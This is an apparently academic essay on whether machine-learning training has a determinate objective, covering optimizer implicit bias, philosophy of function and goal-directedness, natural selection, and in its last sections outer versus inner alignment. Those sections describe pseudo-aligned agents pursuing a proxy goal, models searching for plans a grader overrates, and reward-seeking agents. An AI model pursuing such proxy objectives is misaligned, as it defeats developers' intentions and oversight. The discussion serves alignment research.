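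Something doesn't have a purpose just because feedback keeps it in place. *Functional explanation* describes a pebble that props up a rock in a stream. The rock keeps the pebble from washing away, so the pebble is there because of its effect, and Wright's analysis wrongly implies that its function is to prop up the rock. Christopher Boorse gives another counterexample, a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it.

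Millikan treats feedback as a sign of purpose, but holds that a thing's purpose depends on its history. Roughly, a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things and exists because of what they did, or if something with its own function produced it to carry out that function. On this account, the sharpness limit has no function if developers kept using gradient descent only because it lowers the loss. But if a developer chose a high learning rate to get a flatter solution, the limit would serve a purpose, and ending in a sharp region would be a failure.

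If developers choose optimizers in this way, as Pascanu and colleagues recommend, some biases that are now side effects will acquire functions, even if the code stays the same. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find the objective by studying the training run alone.

### Manner or aim

One side of the dispute holds that an implicit bias is only part of how training reduces the loss, and not part of its goal. This fits plain gradient descent on a loss that is zero along the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Starting from (0, 0), it finds (1, 2), the solution with the smallest norm. But (0, 0) has an even smaller norm, and training leaves it immediately because the loss there is higher. Training also doesn't restore the small norm if someone moves the parameters from (1, 2) to (3, 1). The loss is zero there too, so gradient descent leaves them in place, although the norm has risen from 2.24 to 3.16.

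Implicit biases also depend on details that have nothing to do with what a network predicts, such as the parameterization. In a simple ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction, and therefore the loss, unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this kind of rescaling can still change how an optimizer behaves. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that the tiny constant in Muon can determine its long-run solution. It would be odd to call a solution that depends on such a detail the aim of training.

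The other side replies that when many solutions have the same loss, the bias decides the outcome, so it should count equally as the objective. Suppose a walker heads for the coast but always drifts left. The drift, rather than the goal of reaching the coast, explains which beach the walker reaches, but that doesn't make the beach the destination. The random seed can also decide between solutions with equal loss, and nobody considers it part of the objective. Unlike a seed, a bias pushes many runs the same way, but a steady wind could also push many walkers the same way without changing their destination.

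A better argument for including biases in the goal is that some of them override the loss when the two conflict, so they affect where training ends up as well as how it gets there. Sign descent with a weight decay of 1 settles at (1, 1), where the loss is 2, although solutions with zero loss lie outside its box. If someone moves the parameters out of the box, the decay brings them back. At the edge of stability, the central flow likewise removes the part of the descent that would raise the sharpness.

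A programmer can also sometimes get the same pull either by adding a term to the loss or changing the optimizer. If the added term would count as part of the objective, it is hard to see why the same pull from the optimizer shouldn't. The comparison with a gait therefore fits the preference for small norms much better than it fits weight decay, even though both count as implicit biases.

### Experiments that match the loss

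How much a bias matters in practice depends on how different two models with the same loss can be. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested this using artificial text from sources with known probabilities, so they knew the lowest possible loss. For text from a random grammar, it was 3.196. They trained transformers with 235 million parameters to fill in missing tokens, then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal features to identify parts of the grammar:

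| | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on one grammar task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with AdamW | 3.204 | 49.2% |
| Training meant to spoil the features | 3.206 | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 39.7% |

The table predicts the missing tokens perfectly but is the least useful for the grammar task. However, the model with spoiled features had an extra training objective, so implicit bias isn't the only difference in this comparison. The comparison shows that worse solutions with nearly the same loss exist, and that ordinary training doesn't produce them.

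Liu and colleagues have cleaner evidence from runs that continued after the loss had leveled off. Accuracy on downstream tasks rose by 1.6% in one case and 4.0% in another, while the total curvature of the loss fell. They prove that SGD drifts toward lower total curvature among solutions with equal loss, as it does with label noise. Text is never fully predictable, so batch gradients keep varying even at the minimum, and no noise has to be added. But they trained their models with AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover.

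Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, varied the optimizer in larger models trained on realistic data. Ordinary training often adds up the gradients of several small batches, all computed at the same parameters, before each update. Nexus instead moves a copy of the model a little after each small batch, then gives the copy's total movement to AdamW in place of the gradient. Because each gradient depends on the moves before it, the procedure tends to favor parameters where different batches' gradients point in similar directions. With 3 billion parameters, the results were:

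| | AdamW | AdamW with Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Loss on a different collection of text | 1.302 | 1.290 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 37.1% | 40.3% |

The 15-point gain on GSM8K exaggerates how much the model changed, because the loss on that benchmark fell only from 1.259 to 1.227. With 1 billion parameters, the two pretraining losses were equal, and Nexus gained 2 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on average.

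Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of the bias by changing the size of the copy's moves. Raising the size from 0.01 to 0.10 increased average accuracy from 38.2% to 40.2%, with almost no change in pretraining loss. At 0.40 the gradients were even more similar, but the loss rose to 1.622 and accuracy fell to 37.7%. This is good evidence that the bias itself affects the result. The designers also intended this bias. If the batches' gradients had not become more similar, Nexus would have failed at its purpose, even though its code contains no term for similarity.

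Comparisons between standard optimizers are harder to interpret, because the better optimizer often lowers the loss as well. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Muon raised average accuracy by 2.3 points over AdamW but also lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that when language models pretrained with Muon or Adam were fine-tuned the same way with Adam, those pretrained with Muon had lower perplexity. A lower starting loss could explain some of that advantage. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), using Muon throughout balanced learning and forgetting better than AdamW on general instructions, but about equally well on mathematics and code.

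Outside language modeling, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) finds that the optimizer can determine which function a network learns for predicting financial time series, even when test losses are statistically indistinguishable. *Identity Crisis* (2019) reported that image networks trained to a global minimum with different optimizers gave drastically different outputs on test images.

Other experiments change the computed loss and keep the optimizer, as Zhang and colleagues did with random labels. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) studied how a language model's pretraining loss relates to its loss on later tasks. Changing the pretraining data, which changes the computed loss even if the formula stays the same, had the largest effect on that relationship, while optimizer settings had little or no effect. The settings developers normally try may therefore rarely have effects as large as those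 of Nexus. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because replacing the training text is a much bigger change than adjusting a learning rate.

### Functions without goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that something can have a function without having a goal. Training gives functions to features of a network by keeping combinations of weights that have the right effects and changing the others. A whole system has a goal only if the learning that shaped it was sensitive to how its outputs lead to later rewards.

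Butlin's examples are DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, and the image classifier AlexNet. DQN can learn to make a move that scores nothing because it leads to a position where high scores are possible. AlexNet receives the correct label for each image, and its answers don't affect which image comes next. Butlin therefore attributes a goal to DQN but not to AlexNet. On this view, a language model trained only to predict text also lacks a goal, because its predictions during training don't affect its later inputs. Generating long texts after training doesn't change this, because Butlin's criterion is how the system learned.

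Butlin's argument concerns trained systems, but one can apply the same standard to training. Each gradient step affects the gradient at the next step, yet plain gradient descent doesn't use information about that effect. It never raises the loss now as a means of lowering it further later. By this standard, gradient descent has no goal, so neither the loss nor the implicit bias is its goal. It can still have a function, since Butlin notes that forms of learning have their own functions, which come from evolution or design.

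### Different objectives for different purposes

A pluralist would say that the right objective depends on the question. For example, one would use the function that GRPO actually maximizes to predict where GRPO training settles. One would use the loss that the code computed from a particular batch of answers to explain the update made on that batch. One would use the stated objective, which can have a quite different optimum, to decide whether the developers got what they said they were training for.

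Philosophers of biology accept some pluralism about functions. *Functions* (Godfrey-Smith, 1993) describes much of the later work as refining Wright's idea, but Garson distinguishes a function that something can fail to perform from a looser sense that covers whatever its structure lets it do. Millikan similarly says that clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, although they have no purpose. In that looser sense, the edge of stability functions as a limit on sharpness.

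Pluralism sometimes makes it hard to tell whether people disagree. Garson complains that it is often difficult to decide whether two theorists disagree about what functions are or are using the word in different senses. Similarly, one person may call an implicit bias the goal of training because it predicts the outcome, while another denies that it is the goal because no run counts as a failure for lacking the bias. They may mean different things by "goal". They could still disagree about whether changing the optimizer would change a model's behavior, which an experiment can settle.

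Cross-entropy may be the right objective for explaining each update in pretraining, but that doesn't mean it alone predicts what the finished model will do with an unfamiliar input. A developer could also cite the intended aim when a model behaves well and the computed loss when it behaves badly. To prevent this, people would have to say, before seeing the result, which objective they will judge a run by.

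Responsibility may not depend on deciding what the objective is, since people are also responsible for side effects they could have foreseen. A developer who knows that dividing by answer length makes wrong answers longer is responsible for the longer answers, even if the reward doesn't include length.

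## Whether pursuing a goal requires a determinate objective

People who disagree about which objective a training run has can still agree that it has one. A more radical argument concludes that training processes pursue no goals at all. Its first premise is that anything that pursues a goal has a determinate objective, meaning that there is a fact about how the objective ranks every relevant outcome. Its second premise is that training processes have no determinate objective.

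There is some support for the claim that training has no determinate objective. Even a complete update rule doesn't fix an objective until someone chooses a metric, and a run with several stages doesn't descend a single function. The argument that pursuing a goal requires a determinate objective is that a goal has to separate success from failure. If a toy run stops at w = 3, it succeeded if the goal was to reach 3 and failed if the goal was to make w as large as possible. Unless there is a fact about which goal the run had, there is no fact about whether it succeeded.

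### Four kinds of indeterminacy

An objective can be indeterminate in several ways:

- Vague: it has borderline cases. Some models are clearly helpful assistants and some clearly aren't, but for others there may be no answer.
- Incomplete: it leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. A developer may want high scores in both math and search without any view on how many points of one are worth a point of the other.
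- Changing: it ranks everything at each moment, but differently at different moments, as when a run moves from predicting text to earning rewards.
- Underdetermined by the evidence: it may be perfectly definite, but the observations fit several objectives.

Vague and incomplete objectives are test cases for whether pursuing a goal requires a determinate objective, because they don't rank everything. A change in the objective during training supports the claim about training only if an objective has to last for the whole run.

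Underdetermination supports that claim only if our being unable to tell what the goal is means there is no fact about it, which doesn't always follow. Larry Wright's example is freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. On his account, this keeps both their light and their oxygen supply steady, but experiments with artificial light can show that steady light is the goal. The choice of metric is a harder case, because the underdetermination remains even when we know every update the code would make.

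A loss function that ties two solutions still ranks them definitely. For example, a loss that is zero wherever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 ranks (1, 2) and (−1, 3) as exactly equal. Anyone who accepts the computed loss as the objective should therefore reject the claim that a training run with a fixed loss has no determinate objective, however strong the run's implicit bias.

### Persistence and plasticity

The classic accounts of goal-directed behavior require much less than a complete ranking. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behavior purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that steers toward its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't because its movement has no final condition, even though people design clocks for a purpose. The torpedo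 relies on negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the behavior. In the toy run, the gradient w − 3 is this kind of error signal.

A feedback process can also have a target and fail to reach it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light but overshoots, so its swings grow until it misses. Gradient descent does the same when the learning rate is too high for the curvature.

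Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel later developed this approach around two properties, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. Nagel's example was the system that keeps human blood at about 90% water.

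Gradient descent on the toy loss has both properties with respect to w = 3. When the loss has a line of solutions, gradient descent has both properties with respect to the line but not to any point on it, because different starting points lead to different solutions and training doesn't correct a shift along the line. So on this account training has a goal, which is to fit the example, but the goal doesn't rank the ways of fitting it.

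But a marble in a bowl meets the same conditions, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns after a push. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues that attempts to exclude such cases fail. Nagel required the balance between disturbing and restoring forces to come from the way a system is built, not from laws of nature alone. For example, if a steam engine's governor is disconnected, its arms no longer respond to the engine's speed. Bedau replies that the marble also stops returning if someone shatters the bowl. He thinks these attempts fail because they define goals without reference to value. Gradient flow resembles a marble rolling through thick syrup, so persistence and plasticity are weak evidence that training pursues a goal.

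In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further problems. A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole is hunting a mouse, but there is no mouse for its behavior to lead to. The second problem is to explain what makes a mouse the cat's goal, rather than a bird, if no mouse appears. One answer is that the cat would chase a mouse if one came out, but it would also go for a bowl of cream. Tugby adds a case in which the cat's owner would offer it salmon just as the mouse appeared. The cat would then take the salmon, although it had been hunting a mouse.

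Training can have a missing goal too. For example, a classifier's log loss may have no minimum, yet training keeps lowering it. Describing the goal as a direction of improvement instead of an end state avoids this problem. Anyone can restart a run from a different setting, so it is also easier to check what code would do than what a cat would do.

The problem of multiple goals remains. Tugby discusses a bird of prey that always wounds its prey without killing it. We can't tell from its behavior alone whether it keeps failing to kill or succeeding at wounding. Similarly, when GRPO settles away from the optimum of the stated objective, we can ask whether it is failing to optimize that objective or succeeding at optimizing another.

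When a cat chases a mouse, something inside the cat presumably makes the mouse its goal. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) thinks that the most promising account of goals as objective requires an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behavior. The representation need not be conscious. Training code partly fits this account. In supervised training, it stores the correct answers, compares the network's outputs with them and changes the parameters to reduce the difference. But it stores no description of the finished network or of how the network should treat new inputs. If the stored answers fix the goal, the goal is definite only for the training examples.

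### Vague ends and incomplete preferences

People often pursue ends that they haven't made precise. The philosophers Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins argued that we deliberate about ends as well as means. Someone who has to give a wedding speech wants it to be good, and then decides that it should be short and about how the couple met. This decision is partly about what a good speech would be, not just about how to produce one. They were pursuing the goal even before they decided this, since they could already rule out insulting the guests. Henry Richardson argues in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* that people can rationally make an end more specific, and that how they should do so depends partly on their other ends.

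This case doesn't carry over well to gradient descent. Training also moves from many acceptable results to one, but not because of any reason to prefer that result. Gradient descent and sign descent reach different solutions in the two-parameter example, but neither rule involves judging which solution fits the data in a better way. The developers do deliberate, as when NVIDIA's team added a recovery stage after a long-document score fell, which helped to specify what they wanted from a good model. If training includes the developers' decisions, it can pursue a vague end in the same way as the speaker.

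Incomplete preferences carry over better. Consider the math and search scores of three checkpoints from the experiment by Wang and colleagues:

| Checkpoint | Math | Search |
|---|---|---|
| After math training | 25.8 | 22.0 |
| After search training | 23.3 | 45.2 |
| After retail training | 6.0 | 14.6 |

Suppose a developer cares only about these two tasks and prefers one model to another only if it is better at both. The developer can reject the retail checkpoint but has no preference between the math and search checkpoints. Those two aren't tied, because raising both of the math checkpoint's scores by one point would improve it without making it better than the search checkpoint. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", which is different from being equally good.

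Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that utility theory does not need the assumption that an agent ranks every pair of options. Under his other assumptions, some utility function still gives the preferred option in each ranked pair a higher value, but it also ranks pairs that the agent doesn't. Here, adding the two scores puts the search checkpoint first, while counting math ten times as much puts the math checkpoint first, by 280.0 to 278.2. Isaac Levi's theory of choice permits any option that is best under at least one acceptable weighting, so it allows either of these checkpoints but never the retail one.

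Incomplete preferences can leave a developer with a worse model. The developer might swap the math checkpoint for the search one, then swap that for a damaged math checkpoint with scores of 24.8 and 21.0. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the final model is worse at both tasks than the original. The developer can avoid this by keeping a record of what they gave up. Plain gradient descent keeps no such record, although developers can compare a model with earlier checkpoints.

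A process doesn't need to deliberate to act on an incomplete ranking. Suppose a rule moves w only when the move lowers both ½(w − 2)² and ½(w − 4)². If w starts at 0, it rises to 2 and stops, and if it starts at 6, it falls to 4 and stops. Between 2 and 4 it stays put, because any move would raise one of the losses. The rule is plastic and persistent with respect to this interval, and a run that ended at 7 would have failed. A defender of the requirement could reply that the rule has a complete objective, the distance to the interval, which ranks all points inside it as tied. That description fits the moves as well as the incomplete ranking does. So if the rule pursues a goal, it does so whether or not there is a fact about how the goal ranks 2.5 and 3.5.

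### The frog's target

Frogs snap at flies, but they also snap at other small, dark, moving things, such as pellets, so philosophers disagree about what the frog's target is. Karen Neander argues that the frog's visual system represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what it responds to. Fred Dretske doubted that simple detectors have a single determinate target unless the animal can learn new ways of recognizing it. The frog is hunting whichever view is right, but whether it makes a mistake when it catches a pellet depends on what its target is.

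The frog case is closer to training than the wedding speech is, because the frog doesn't deliberate about its target. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to good answers but also to bad answers that contain apologies. The training can be described as aiming at good answers or as aiming at high-scoring ones. Under both descriptions, a good answer with a high score is a success and a bad answer with a low score is a failure. A bad answer with an apology, which corresponds to the pellet, is a failure under the first description but a success under the second.

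The frog differs from training because we already have reasons, such as its hunger and its need for food, to think that the frog pursues something. The fact that a frog can hunt with an uncertain target doesn't show that training pursues anything.

The cases of the speaker, the developer and the frog all count against requiring an objective to settle whether every outcome is a success. They do not show that something can pursue a goal when its objective settles no outcomes, because each case includes some clear successes and failures. A more plausible requirement is that an objective settle some outcomes, including enough of the ones that matter to distinguish success from failure.

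### What natural selection maximizes

Natural selection is the closest precedent for this dispute. It changes populations and produces things that look designed, all without deliberation. Population geneticists have shown that average fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring, can fall under selection, although biologists long described selection as increasing it.

Suppose animals meet in pairs and pass their behavior on to their offspring. A cooperator leaves 3 offspring if its partner cooperates and none if it doesn't. A non-cooperator leaves 4 with a cooperator and 1 with another non-cooperator. When 90% of animals cooperate, cooperators average 2.7 offspring and non-cooperators 3.7, for an overall average of 2.8. Selection favors the non-cooperators, so in the next generation only 86.8% cooperate and the average falls to 2.74. Eventually almost nobody cooperates and the average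 approaches 1, the lowest for any mix of the two types. Yet each animal then leaves as many offspring as it can, given what the others do.

P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964 that average fitness can fall from one generation to the next even when each genetic type has a fixed fitness. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) summarizes this result along with Moran's findings that average fitness doesn't depend on the frequencies of the individual genes alone and that a population's resting points don't generally correspond to stationary values of average fitness.

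A model simpler than Moran's shows how inheritance can cause this. Suppose each individual has one version of each of two genes, either A or a for the first and either B or b for the second. AB and ab individuals have a fitness of 1, and Ab and aB individuals have a fitness of ½. If half the population is AB and half is ab, average fitness is 1. After random mating, with each offspring equally likely to get either parent's version of each gene, a quarter of the offspring are Ab or aB, so average fitness falls to 0.875, even though the frequencies of A and B are still one half.

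R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930 seemed to show that selection always raises average fitness. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains that the theorem is true only of a partial change in average fitness, calculated by holding each gene's average effect on fitness at its old value. In the cooperation example, the corresponding calculation keeps the two types' fitnesses at 2.7 and 3.7 and updates only their shares of the population. The calculated average rises from 2.80 to 2.83, but the actual average falls to 2.74. Birch argues that the partial change isn't the effect of selection, because selection also changes the average effects. Self-play is similar, because each update improves the model only against an opponent that the next update replaces.

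Some biologists look instead for a quantity that individual organisms maximize. Alan Grafen has tried to formally link changes in gene frequencies to the choices of an agent maximizing fitness. Birch concludes that these links don't establish a biologically significant maximization principle either. Sickle-cell disease is a difficult case for any such principle. In places with malaria, carrying one copy of the sickle-cell gene is an advantage but carrying two causes disease, so selection maintains a mix in which some individuals have low fitness. Birch recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

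Levin and Grafen (2019) defend inclusive fitness in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, though they accept that a fully general result faces technical difficulties. Inclusive fitness counts an organism's effects on its own reproduction and, weighted by relatedness, on that of its relatives. Fromhage and colleagues propose adding the benefits and costs that an individual receives from others. Wild and West (2026) reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that this new quantity alone doesn't predict the direction of selection, but they also call the idea that organisms seem designed to maximize fitness a useful approximation.

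Calling organisms agents is different from calling selection an agent, though this distinction doesn't settle whether selection has a goal. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha accepts calling organisms agents when their traits evolved to serve a single overall purpose, but thinks that calling selection itself an agent often leads to confusion. One can say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself without saying that selection wanted cacti to survive. By analogy, the radical argument could be right about training even if a trained model pursues goals.

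Training on a fixed loss can more plausibly be said to have an objective than natural selection can. The training code computes the loss, and small enough full-batch gradient steps lower it, whereas a population doesn't compute its average fitness and selection isn't similarly guaranteed to raise it. Natural selection is a closer precedent for self-play and performative prediction, where each step is an improvement under conditions that the step then changes.

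### Weaker requirements

Training often has an objective even without a chosen metric, if an objective needs to rank only some pairs of settings. Under the rule dx/dt = x − x³, for example, whether 1 ranks as better than −1 depends on the metric. But every function that decreases along the rule's paths ranks 0.8 as better than 0.5, because a run that starts at 0.5 passes through 0.8 on its way to 1. This gives a definite partial ranking, in which one setting is better than another if training leads from the second to the first. The two-player xy game lacks even this ranking, because its path returns to where it started.

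A partial ranking makes the radical argument fail for many ordinary runs, but it doesn't establish that those runs pursue goals. The marble has such a ranking too, as does any process that keeps moving without returning to its earlier states. At most, a ranking determines what would count as progress if the process had a goal.

One could also allow a goal for each stage. Someone who trains as a lawyer and then retrains as a doctor had a definite goal both times, even if no single goal explains both. Pretraining and reinforcement learning can likewise have separate goals. But if the stages are short enough, the idea becomes trivial, because each temporal-difference update has its own loss and so every step would have a goal. It is reasonable to require that a stage last long enough for the process to correct a disturbance, which rules out a single update but not a long stretch of pretraining.

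### Measuring goal-directedness

Goal-directedness could also come in degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score based on Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps to predict its behavior. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues some goal than by guessing at random. To avoid assuming perfect competence, it covers agents at every level of skill, each as random as that level allows.

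In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best goal-based model predicts this with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behavior is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

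Researchers can apply the measure without a known utility function by searching a class of functions, or every function of some chosen variables, for the one that predicts best. But someone still has to choose the variables. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 with respect to getting cheese and 0.69 with respect to its own movements. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so scoring a language model by the text it writes would reveal little.

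Another experiment tested agents in a small grid world whose target region covered between one and four squares along each of two edges. As the region grew, the score for the agents' actual reward fell, because more policies did well on that reward and success was therefore weaker evidence of a goal. When the method instead searched for a utility function, the score stayed high. The agents went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the one in the reward predicted their behavior better. A high score therefore doesn't mean the best-fitting function is the reward that produced the behavior.

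The same idea applies to the toy training run if we treat each update as a choice between raising and lowering w. If every run starts below 3 and hasn't yet reached it, "get close to 3" and "make w large" both predict every choice and score 0.69 per step. If half the runs start above 3, "get close to 3" still scores 0.69, but "make w large" scores 0. A wider range of starts can rule out some goals, but it can't show that the updates are choices, which this calculation assumes.

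Later work varies in how much it assumes about the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 measure that accounts for a language model's ability on a task, and so distinguishes a lack of goal-directedness from a lack of ability. In that measure, the task supplies the goal. The 2026 paper itself looks for goal-relevant representations inside language-model agents, without assuming a specific reward structure. This may help with the problem of multiple goals, since two agents that behave alike may represent different things.

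*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that any such measure is objective and holds that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Okasha raises a similar possibility about biology. If processes as different as a tadpole's development and a salmon's migration share no inner mechanism, people may group them together only because both remind them of someone trying to achieve something.

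If calling a process goal-directed means only that such a description fits its behavior, however, there is little reason to require a determinate objective, because several descriptions can fit the same process and each can be useful for different predictions. "Training pursues a low cross-entropy" would then be a good description to the extent that it predicts, for example, a pretrained model's calibration. It would be a poor one where two optimizers reach the same loss but produce different networks.

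## Outer and inner alignment without a clear training objective

AI safety researchers often split the problem of getting a model to do what people want into two parts. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines both in terms of a base objective, whatever criterion training uses to select among possible models. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers want, and inner alignment means matching the trained model's own objective to the base objective.

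Both definitions need a base objective, which Hubinger and colleagues describe in two ways. They define it generally as the criterion that training uses, but for machine learning they describe it as the specified loss function. These can differ. GRPO, for example, can settle far from the optimum of its stated objective. If the base objective is the function that GRPO actually maximizes, training optimized it successfully and any fault is in the objective. If it is the stated formula, the formula may have been fine, with the fault being that training didn't reach its optimum.

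Inner alignment also requires the model to have an objective. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, and image classifiers generally don't either. Their term for a trained model that does search in this way is "mesa-optimizer".

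"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates an inner alignment failure with an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might head for a door or for something red. If it heads for red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, meaning its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere.

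This counts as an inner failure only because the reward program detects doors of any color. Suppose the programmer had instead written a program that detects doors by their redness, and nothing else in the training mazes was red. Every reward and every update would have been the same, and so would the agent. But this program would reward reaching a red object in the new maze, so the same behavior would now be an outer failure. The two programs differ only in rewards that were never given during training and so had no effect on the agent.

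### What GPT-3 was trained to predict

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, asked what the base objective was for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. An inner failure would involve GPT-3 doing much worse by the base objective in use than in training, so the base objective has to cover new prompts. Kokotajlo considered four readings:

- predict the next word;
- predict the next word as if the text were typical internet text from 2019;
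- predict the next word as if the text were a random sample from the training dataset, with the developers' weights on its parts;
- do the same with only the text that GPT-3 actually saw, in the proportions in which it saw it.

"Predict the next word" and "predict 2019 internet text" can require different predictions on a new prompt, such as the opening of a news article dated March 2026. A page written in 2019 with that date would probably be fiction or a forecast, so a model that continued the article as science fiction could do well at predicting 2019 text and badly at predicting the real article.

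The two readings based on the dataset fit what happened in training more closely, but they give no score on prompts outside the data. Two models that agree on all the training text get the same score, whatever they do elsewhere. No response to a new prompt can then count as worse by the base objective, so pseudo-alignment is impossible by definition. One participant in the discussion accepted this and saw no problem with it. On that view, there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received on text it never trained on, only about what signal it would have received.

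Evan Hubinger replied that Kokotajlo was asking the wrong question. He prefers to ask for a training story, which consists of a training goal and a training rationale. The goal describes how the desired model would work internally, and the rationale explains why training would produce that model rather than another. Much of the optimism about language models rests on the hope that they will generalize in some better way than by optimizing cross-entropy, so it is true but unhelpful to tell their developers that a model might not optimize it. Hubinger still uses "outer" and "inner" for training stories whose goal is a model that optimizes a specified objective.

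Kokotajlo tried to save the original terms by suggesting that one could admit the base objective is ambiguous, list its reasonable readings, and worry about models that are misaligned with all of them. He also used the ambiguity to challenge people who expect a model simply to pursue what it was trained on. One can ask them which reading they mean, and why the model couldn't have learned one of the others.

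That argument is good, but the proposed repair has a gap. The dataset readings don't score new prompts, so no behavior on a new prompt can conflict with them. The list has to leave them out or extend them to new prompts. Kokotajlo also worried that training stories would make it easier for developers to persuade themselves that a model will do what they meant. With the older terms, a critic can at least point to differences between the programmed objective and human values. Another participant thought that training stories only expose wishful thinking that was already there.

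### Where implicit bias belongs

A training rationale can mention the optimizer, the starting point and the order of the data, which have no obvious place in the split between outer and inner alignment. In the earlier example with two parameters and one training example, gradient descent and sign descent both reach zero loss, but the resulting models output 1 and 1.67, respectively, for the new input (1, 0). If the developers wanted 1 and used sign descent, they would get 1.67 despite zero training loss.

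This isn't an inner failure by the 2019 definitions, because a model with two parameters doesn't search for anything. One could argue that it's an outer failure because the loss should have ruled out the unwanted solution. By that standard, though, almost every loss for a large network fails, since the random-label experiments suggest that some networks fit all the correct training labels and still do no better than chance on new images. One could also count the optimizer's bias as part of the base objective, because it helps select the model. The failure would then be outer because training optimized its full criterion and that criterion was wrong.

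The red-door example has the same structure. Seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward in training, so something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns. Implicit bias therefore does much to determine whether a model is inner-aligned. More data can resolve the ambiguity in both cases. In mazes with blue doors, the two goals would earn different rewards, and a second training example with input (1, 0) and answer 1 would leave (1, 2) as the only perfect fit.

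Weight decay is harder to treat this way because it can override the loss. Sign descent with a weight decay of 1 keeps both weights between −1 and 1, so the second example wouldn't help, because (1, 2) lies outside that range. The developers would have to change the decay.

### Asking what was rewarded

Steven Byrnes's version of the distinction between outer and inner alignment doesn't require an objective for the training process as a whole. It depends only on whether training rewarded the wrong behavior, which developers can check in their logs, as with the reward model that favored apologies.

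Some researchers extend this test to behavior that first appears after training. They call such behavior an outer problem if the training reward, or a natural generalization of it, would have rated the behavior highly. This works for a maze, where one can run the reward program on the new behavior. It works less well for GPT-3, because its loss requires a correct next word and a conversation with a user doesn't provide one. People then have to decide which generalization is natural, and they can disagree for the same reasons they disagreed about the base objective.

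Alex Turner, who had already objected to the idea that a loss represents a goal, rejects the split between outer and inner alignment. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he describes it as a three-step plan: capture what people want in a loss function, train a model on it, and make that function the model's only goal. He thinks each step is needlessly difficult or rests on an unnecessary assumption.

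Suppose developers want diamonds and build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. A model that optimizes only for the grader's output isn't optimizing for diamonds, and it will search for plans that the grader overrates. Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for any grader. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws.

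Byrnes's test would flag those treats because they reward something other than the intended behavior, yet the training works. So a mismatch between reward and intention matters only if it leads to a bad result, and judging that requires some idea of what the rewards teach. Turner's alternative is also weakest here, because he doubts that a precise theory of what training teaches will arrive in time, though he expects rougher insights to help. One reader agreed that loss functions work like chisels but drew the opposite conclusion, that alignment is harder because developers control the result less directly. Turner accepts the simpler picture of training as maximizing reward in the case of a game like chess, where a program can detect a win.

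### Whether models pursue reward

Inner alignment succeeds when a model pursues its training reward. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning generally won't produce such a model. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can have only one.

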